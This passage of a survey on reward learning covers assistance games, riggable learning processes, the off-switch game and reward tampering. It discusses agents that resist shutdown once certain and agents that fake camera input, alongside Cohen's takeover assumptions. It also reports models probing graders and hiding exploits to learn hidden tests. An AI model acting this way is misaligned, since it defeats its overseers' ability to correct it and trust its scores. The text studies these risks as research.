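Asking is a form of exploration because it has an immediate downside but improves the robot's later choice. Unlike the maze agent, which could learn only which rewards were available, this robot learns which reward function it should use.

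If the robot couldn't ask, its uncertainty about the reward wouldn't affect its behavior. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game*, an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves as if that function were the average of the possible ones. For the robot, that average is 0 for both drinks.

The value of asking also depends on how sure the robot already is. If it believes with probability p that the user wants tea, serving tea is worth 2p − 1, so it should ask only if p is below 0.95. An unreliable answer is worth less. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking when p is 0.5 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If no possible answer would change what the robot serves, asking loses 0.1, however much the robot might learn about the user.

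Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant that makes this comparison. It lists several guesses at what the user means, simulates how the user would answer a question under each guess, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied only 44% of the preferences.

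When the simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the assistant asked fewer questions, because a correction would give it much of the same information. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. The simulated users were language models, so it is unclear how well the assistant would predict real people's answers.

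An agent also has to choose what to ask about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot works out which aspects of a task its teacher conveyed poorly and asks the teacher to compare options that differ in those aspects. In simulation, this improved on a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

### Learning a goal by helping with it

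An assistance game extends the tea-and-coffee problem to long tasks. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, such as which house they are trying to build. The assistant can use everything it has seen so far. It has no separate phase for questions, because anything the person does may be evidence about the goal.

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. The person and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each block either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

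An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even the best PPO variant built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. This assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

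Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for another assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that the first assistant learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

The assistant learned to interpret a broken block through its training. Laidlaw and colleagues supplied a collection of houses, which showed it what people tend to want, and a model of how people build. They tried eight such models. Those that assumed people choose nearly the best action predicted real players poorly, and the best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded play. The researchers also used the true blueprints as the correct answers when training the goal predictor. A designer can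 supply examples of houses, but Alice couldn't have supplied examples of a danger she hadn't thought of.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which a person and an assistant both learn. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

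### When an agent can steer what it learns

The Minecraft assistant can't change the blueprint, but an agent that learns from people may be able to change what they tell it or choose whom to listen to. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor function gives only 1. The child adopts the function recommended by the first parent it asks. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and it wants the most reward, it will ask its mother. It then learns nothing new from her answer, and has chosen its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

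Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R after each complete history h. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with. In symbols,

Σ P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

where the sum runs over histories and e(h) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother leads to the banker function and asking the father leads to the doctor function.

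A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent merely finds out those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum is over possible environments μ. The agent's actions affect the history, and therefore its beliefs about which environment it is in, but they don't affect which reward function is right in each environment.

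The same child can have any of three kinds of process, depending on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Kind of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the coin-toss case, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child's choice can't push the result in either direction on average. But the process is still influenceable, because sometimes the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would then make the child certain of the banker function, and asking the father would make the child certain of the doctor function. If the process only uncovered facts, both functions would have to be right,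 and no fact about the environment can satisfy both.

An influenceable process can lead to bad behaviour even if it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Both functions are equally likely whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

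### The theorems on rigging

A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse by every reward function it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both the banker and doctor functions. The child can ask her and end up as a banker with 10 − 1 = 9, or ask the father and end up as a doctor with 1. It still asks the mother because, like the hedonistic chess agent, it scores each future by the reward function it will have at the end.

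Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it if it follows the best policy for that process. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling, which replaces its reward functions but keeps its structure, would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with one set of reward functions and fail with another.

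Another theorem shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process also has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, so the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

For the coin-toss child, one such process assigns the function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor when both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two functions when they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from its mother can't tell whether its father would agree, and the average of the two possibilities is the banker function, as before. But few parents who both said "banker" would want their child penalised for succeeding as a doctor. So although an unriggable process can always be described as learning facts, those facts may not be about what anyone wants.

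### Two ways to stop the steering

In their paper on the world of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues analyse two designs that make the learning process uninfluenceable.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it treats as an unknown quantity fixed from the start. It treats the user's words and actions as data about that quantity. No action can change the intended reward, so under assumptions like those for the earlier agents, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user tile as soon as possible and then delivers the diamond. The earlier agents either avoided that tile or crossed it only because it was on their way.

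In the other design, called *counterfactual*, the agent maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, writing a message is pointless, because the message is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

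In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has explored enough to know how the user updates the settings can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it maximises that reward. If the agent interferes with the settings itself, its goal stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design in a small gridworld version of the career example. Money for the banker lies one step from the start in one direction, and a stethoscope for the doctor lies one step in the other. The father is one step away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent that asks neither parent remains evenly split between the two reward functions. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the mother, so the researchers count her answer as correct.

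| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

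In the first row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but its learning process counts only answers it has heard, so it wastes four steps. In the second row, it avoids its parents because either parent would give it the less rewarding function. By staying evenly split, it can count half of the banker's reward.

Both designs have drawbacks. An agent with an incentive to learn more about its goal might do so by undesirable means. Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcibly interrogating the user. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy, for example because the user is reacting to something the agent did. A direct learner may also ignore a real correction if it wrongly judges the user's behaviour uninformative.

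### Who checks the prior?

A direct learner needs a prior over reward functions and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence if a given reward function were the intended one. The designer has to supply the likelihood, because the learner never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from its own data how the evidence relates to it. The likelihood also has to specify what the evidence refers to, such as whether a reward is about the diamonds or about the number on a display.

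If either part is wrong, more evidence may not help. Suppose the user wants water, but the robot's prior covers only tea and coffee. The robot will never serve water, however often it asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of the same problem in *Inverse Reward Design*. If a robot described terrain only by its colour values, it might be that no weighted sum of those values could express what Alice wants. The follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), allows true rewards that are not weighted sums, but it still needs a prior over the possible true rewards.

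Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that one mistyped sign can make an agent ignore what a person tells it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, so the agent has good reason to listen to the person. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. If so, the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It will choose that action whatever the person tells it about θ, because both values are greater than 1.

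In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50. That lowers the expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the maximum reward in the game. An order to shut down doesn't help, because the agent treats it as more evidence about θ and carries on. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the order, the person can get an expected reward of 0.9, unless the agent finds a way to avoid situations where the order works.

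Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with their proposal. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers must work out a great deal in advance to make one uninfluenceable.

### An agent that has finished learning

*The Off-Switch Game* explains why an uncertain agent might let people turn it off. A robot is considering a plan that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to a person. Going ahead has an expected value of 1, and switching itself off has a value of 0. The robot can also propose the plan and wait for the person to decide. If the person always decides correctly, the plan will go ahead only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 5.

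The tea-and-coffee calculation also applies when the robot asks for permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting for an answer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, which is still more than 1. If the robot then learns more and becomes 90% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 and waiting is worth about 7.0, so the robot bypasses the person. A robot that is certain of the reward will defer only to someone perfectly rational. This is sometimes what we want. The researchers point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

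*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Learning reduces that uncertainty, so it can remove the robot's reason to defer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised this as an objection to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed much of the work on assistance games. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute.

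According to the objection, an agent lets people correct it only while it expects to learn something from their corrections. Once it has learned everything it can, it will pursue whatever goal its prior and the evidence support. It averages over any remaining uncertainty, as the robot that couldn't ask about drinks did. An agent that foresees this may already resist shutdown so that it can finish learning and act on the result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the off-switch researchers had raised a similar possibility themselves. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

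One reply is that a fully informed agent with a good prior would know what people want, so its refusal to shut down would do no harm. For example, if the robot is sure you want tea and is right, you lose nothing when it stops asking. In the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a commenter calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible".

This reply seems correct, but it depends entirely on the prior and the likelihood. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong, and further learning may not correct an error in the prior or the likelihood. The tests with lava and Minecraft show that uncertainty about the reward can make an agent safer and more useful where its designers' assumptions roughly hold, but they don't show that the agent would accept correction where those assumptions fail. Hudson adds that the off-switch result applies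 only to an agent already trying to maximise what a person values, and building one is an unsolved problem.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. An agent could learn about the intended reward but plan as if its learning process would never change, just as one of their gridworld agents ignored changes to its reward function. It would then have no reason to stop users from replacing a process that was going wrong. Because this protection comes from how the agent plans, the agent doesn't need to interpret the replacement as evidence.

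### An estimate changes under a fixed rule

When the robot hears "tea" and puts down the coffee, exploration has changed its estimate of the intended reward but not the intended reward itself, since the user wanted tea all along.

Armstrong and colleagues' formalism also shows what stays fixed. For any learning process, they define a single reward function over complete histories:

R′(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

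R′ scores each history by averaging its reward under the possible reward functions, weighted by the probability the agent would give each function at the end of that history. An agent that learns its reward and acts on it behaves exactly like one that has been maximising R′ from the beginning. Before the robot asks, R′ already gives 0.9 to asking, hearing "tea" and serving tea, and −1.1 to asking, hearing "tea" and serving coffee.

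The rule that turns histories into beliefs about the reward is therefore fixed by the designer, like the 1 and the 3 in the maze. The robot can use the rule to discover that it was wrong about the drink, but it can't discover from the user's answers that the rule itself is wrong. A designer could let the robot learn which of several rules to trust, but the robot would then need a further rule for choosing among them, which the designer would also have to supply.

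## An agent that tests what its reward signal means

The drinks robot's designer gave it a rule for interpreting what the user said, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no such rule for its reward signal. It receives a series of numbers and has to work out what they depend on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent may conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself rather than what the signal was supposed to measure.

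### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody has told the agent how the world works, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

The number on the box is always correct, so this example sets aside the problem of a badly written reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen objects to the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid trouble by specifying the reward more carefully. Here the intended reward is the number on the box, and nobody could specify it better, but the implemented reward is the number the program reads from the camera's picture.

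The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number in front of the camera. (The names refer to how far each number is from the agent's own computation.) If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same. Both hypotheses then predict every past reward equally well, so by Bayes' rule their relative probability stays at its prior value, however long the agent has run.

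To tell them apart, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, such as a 1 when the box displays 0.6.

| Reward during the test | Hypothesis it rules out | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Proximal | Removes the paper and tries to raise the number on the box by improving the world |
| 1 | Distal | Tries to control what the camera sees |

With this wiring, only the second result can happen. If a designer noticed the paper and typed in 0.6 by hand, that would rule out the camera hypothesis. But the hypothesis that reward is whatever number reaches the agent's computer would still fit every reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

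One of the interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to signal this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward equals the number in front of the camera unless someone is pressing the button.

### What the experiment is worth

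An agent that plans ahead will run the test if it expects more reward from doing so, just as the drinks robot asked a question when the answer was worth more than the user's time. Suppose the agent can keep the box at 0.6, has 1,001 steps left and doesn't discount later rewards. The test takes one step, and the agent cautiously assumes it will get no reward during that step. Let p be the probability it gives to the proximal hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, the agent can then get 1 per step by leaving the paper up. Otherwise it goes back to getting 0.6 per step.

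Without the test: 1,001 × 0.6 = 600.6

With the test: 1,000 × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6) = 600 + 400p

The test is worth running if p is above 0.0015. At p = 0.5, it raises the expected total from 600.6 to 800. With six steps left, the expected total is 3.6 without the test and 3 + 2p with it, so p would have to be above 0.3.

After the test, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera. Someone could take away a piece of paper, so the agent also has a reason to protect the setup. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter point out that it could always use more energy to reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans" will damage the camera. They argue that a sufficiently powerful agent would outcompete people for all the available energy.

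### Six assumptions

Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with a large bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments to tell the hypotheses apart cost it little.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, it is probably possible for it to take over the world.
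6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two lead to the claim that people couldn't stop what follows. Whether an agent would reinterpret its reward therefore depends only on the first four. The third matters most, since an agent that assigns almost no probability to the proximal hypothesis has no reason to test it. Cohen says this assumption holds for some agents and fails for others.

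*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for which the second assumption fails too. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. If both hypotheses about the camera are among them, skipping the test is worth 600.6 under either one. Running the test is worth only 600 if the distal hypothesis is right, so the agent doesn't run it.

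The agent has to be pessimistic enough. If the share were 50% and the agent gave the proximal hypothesis a probability of 60%, that hypothesis would be the only one in the set, and the agent would cover the camera. Pessimism also discourages useful exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. But the agent is an idealisation, and in general the calculations it needs are intractable.

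### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe an earlier thought experiment in which a "delusion box" between the agent and the world gives the agent direct control over everything it observes. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program that can replace what the world sends back with any other observation. At first the program passes everything through unchanged.

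Ring and Orseau compare four ideal agents, each with access to a box that lets it alter its own observations and reward. The reinforcement learning agent sets its reward to 1, the maximum. The agent with a goal defined by its observations feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The agent that tries to predict its observations makes them trivially predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it has written itself.

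For the reinforcement learning agent, they work out how confident it has to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P, counting a failed attempt as worth nothing. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward wherever there is no box. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

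P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. This is much higher than the 0.15% for the paper test because the bound doesn't count any reward from returning to honest work after a failure.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to reach this confidence. Cohen and colleagues explain why it would explore. The two papers also reach similar conclusions about what the agent does next. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, the reinforcement learning agent behaved, in a simplified case, exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It can fake its reward and still see everything else, so it can watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world as well, which makes threats harder for them to notice.

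*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Every reward it observes afterwards is about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

### Fake diamonds

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a short formula separates the two numbers that the camera agent confuses:

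r = d(ř)

ř is the reward that a judge gives after looking at the world, r is the reward the agent observes, and d is the process that turns ř into r. Normally d leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensor to report 1 whatever the judge decides, d always returns 1. The judge's standards haven't changed, but r no longer gives the agent any information about them.

Everitt and colleagues studied a related problem in another version of their rocks-and-diamonds world, in which the reward function works correctly but receives false information. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by visiting this tile until all four squares in its view show fake diamonds, then walking to the goal area.

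If the agent and the reward function share a camera, faking the camera's input also obscures the agent's view of where it is going. The agent avoids this problem when the reward function has its own camera, as the magic box does.

The main remedy they analyse is Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can predict that the image will stay in view as it moves, so an accurate model won't include that image as a diamond in the goal area. If the reward depends on the diamonds in the model, adding more pictures doesn't increase it.

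Everitt and colleagues show that this works only under certain conditions. The reward function must read the model correctly. Suppose the model stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reversed the two numbers, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to protect its model from further change, while one that plans as if the model will stay the same has no such incentive. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal how the task is going. In the gridworld they do, because the view is accurate at first and the agent can restore it later by adding a fifth picture, which removes all the pictures.

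The model has to be accurate too. Hibbard's page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* treats this as a minor worry, arguing that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler failures, like a person mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, before wireheading (taking control of its own reward) becomes a concern.

This remedy doesn't fully answer Cohen and colleagues, because it assumes that the designers can identify the diamonds in the agent's model and write a reward for them. The agent with the camera instead has to learn from its rewards which part of its model matters. If the candidates were "the number on the box" and "the number in front of the camera", the same experiment would show which one was rewarded. Cohen thinks designers might be able to state a goal directly, but has seen no convincing proposal for turning a sentence such as "make the world better"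 into a program that chooses actions.

### Would a trained model care?

Turner directly challenges this reasoning by arguing that training need not produce a model that seeks reward. A model that had learned to pursue outcomes in the world instead would have no reason to use the paper, even if it could correctly predict what the paper would do.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, so it must treat the score as evidence about what it should do. Cohen considers this the same as trying to maximise reward, and doubts that an agent could become much better than people at earning reward without trying to. Cohen would describe a chess program that supposedly "just wants to win" as certain that reward comes only from winning. On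 this view, the third assumption fails for Turner's models.

The video games show that a capable agent must be able to investigate an unfamiliar source of reward, but not that it would do so everywhere. A person can learn the scoring rules of a new game in minutes without wanting a high score in anything else. Cohen's redescription also leaves out a difference in how the two agents would respond to evidence. If the chess program's "belief" about reward is a goal, it has no reason to change its behaviour when it discovers another source of reward.

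Some evidence suggests that current models investigate how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues found that both early and late checkpoints of o3 looked for the grader, for instance by opening a grading script, in up to a third of samples on their tests for reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. This was an experiment on the source of a score, much like the one with the piece of paper. But the model did this on a single task, and the result doesn't show that it was planning to secure its reward in the long term.

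Cohen also responds to the comparison with evolution, which didn't give most people the aim of passing on their genes. Evolution is slow and can test behaviour only in situations that have actually occurred, and it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a policy on imagined situations, including ones where the usual signs of reward don't match the reward itself.

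### Bias, cost and getting caught

Cohen accepts that some agents would favour the intended reading. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving the Earth, a computer and a simulated game. The program would also struggle to design an experiment using only pawn moves. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity to its model. Cohen also expects an agent to be less capable if it is certain of one of two equally supported hypotheses.

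A moderate bias may not be enough, because the test becomes more attractive the further ahead the agent plans. In the earlier example, an agent that gave the proximal hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance would still run the test if it had more than about 1.5 million steps left, which is about 17 days at one step per second. This assumes the agent could keep the paper up the whole time, which people might well prevent.

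The designers might notice the test and switch the agent off at once. With 1,000 steps to follow and p = 0.5, the test is worth running only if the chance of this is below about 25%. At p = 0.1, the limit is about 6%. Cohen agrees that people would shut down an agent that did anything visibly bad without first gaining control, and that the agent would therefore avoid it. Cohen still thinks the fourth assumption holds, because a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment with little downside. That is plausible for an agent with many possible actions, but it depends on how closely people watch the agent, and the argument alone can't settle it.

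Designers could also make experiments unattractive by giving the agent a short horizon, as the example with six steps suggests. Cohen favours this approach but warns that an agent concerned only with the next hour might tamper with the clock that ends the hour. A model that no longer receives rewards after training could still cover the camera, but it would have no way to interpret the result. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings, because they can't learn new goals after training.

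### What the paper changed

When the agent sees the 1 on the paper and receives a reward of 1, it replaces one interpretation of its goal with another. It may then stop trying to improve the world. The reward function has not changed, since the program still reads the number in the camera's picture and passes it on. By exploring, the agent has come to understand the implemented reward more accurately, which gives it a reason to stop pursuing the intended one.

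## Agents that learn or choose internal rewards

The agent with the camera revised its view of what its reward measured, but it could not influence which reward function it learned from. In other designs, a search procedure or the agent itself picks that function, called an internal reward. Choosing between internal rewards requires a higher-level objective. In the earliest work, this objective was an external measure of success that designers applied to the agent's whole life.

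### Searching for a useful reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which internal reward would make a given agent do best by an external measure. They called the measure fitness, because evolution faces a similar problem when it equips animals with hunger and curiosity. An agent learns from a reward function r in an environment drawn from some range, which produces a history h with fitness F(h). The optimal reward function is

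r* = the r with the highest average F(h)

where the average covers both the range of environments and chance. One candidate is fitness itself, paid out step by step, so the optimal reward never does worse than that and may do better.

In one experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 on every step when it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with a 10% chance per step. The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

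The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind. When the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

An agent rewarded only for eating could learn that it needs to drink if it had unlimited time, but this agent had 75,000 steps. A penalty for thirst gave it quicker feedback.

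A later experiment shows how much the best internal reward can differ from the external measure. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The agent sees a worm only when it is on the same square as the worm, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

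| Internal reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating a worm | 1.09 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world predicted food where it had found food before, so it usually got stuck. The best reward gave 0.147 for eating a worm and up to 0.989 for taking an action the agent hadn't taken recently in its current square. An action last taken there ten steps earlier earned about 0.89, six times as much as eating a worm. This reward kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor, where it found the worms.

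The internal reward makes up for the agent's limitations. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this in the same corridors with an agent that could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead. The best internal reward helped considerably at intermediate planning depths but gave no benefit at a depth of eight steps. That depth was enough to reach the worm from anywhere, so the agent could do as well as possible with a reward for worms alone.

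In all these experiments, the designers ran the search. The agent learned where the food was, but its exploration did not change the reward function it was given.

### A reward learned over many lifetimes

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one works only when the functions are simple. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network over many lifetimes to produce the internal reward. In each lifetime, a new agent starts with a random policy and faces a task for many episodes, learning only from the network's rewards. The network's input is everything that has happened in that lifetime, including the task's own rewards.

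Let η be the network's weights and θ the agent's. A change in η affects the rewards, which affect how θ changes, which affects what the agent does and how much task reward it earns. Each link in this chain is differentiable, so the method can calculate which small change to η would have raised the task reward over the whole lifetime, and make that change. Following the chain through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so the method follows it through a limited number and uses a second network to estimate the task reward after that.

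One task had three objects, A, B and C, whose values were fixed within a lifetime but varied between lifetimes. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit A first, then C, and then A again from the third episode onwards, while discouraging B throughout. The reward network could carry information about the objects from one episode to the next, which the agent's policy could not do.

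In a second task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, then to keep returning there. Ordinary novelty bonuses kept encouraging it to go elsewhere even after it had found the goal. In a third task, the agent needed a key to open any box. Agents that learned from the task reward alone never learned to open one, but agents given the learned reward explored nearly as well as possible.

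In one task, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to give negative rewards for the behaviour that was still earning the most. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted faster when the swap came.

The reward for visiting A can therefore change within a lifetime because of what the agent has found. But the tested network had finished training, so its weights already determined how it would respond to each history. Exploration in earlier lifetimes had shaped those weights, always under the same higher-level objective of total task reward.

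RL², a method that trains a policy with memory over the same lifetimes, did better than the learned reward on the same tasks because it didn't have to start each life with random moves. The learned reward had an advantage when the agent's actions changed. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did poorly, but new agents could still learn from the reward. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used a different learning algorithm.

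### A shortcut the search never met

Designers still use this two-level scheme. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the training reward based on the resulting policy's validation score. Other researchers have had language models write the reward as code. An outer measure such as a validation score can filter out a bad internal reward only if the fault shows up during the search.

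Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this directly. The agent has four needs, for new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. Each need starts at 0.5, and the matching event reduces it. The internal reward at each step is the fall in

D = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where h₁ to h₄ are the needs and w₁ to w₄ their weights. A search over the weights and the rates at which needs fall and refill used 1,560 training runs on two tasks with keys, doors and boxes.

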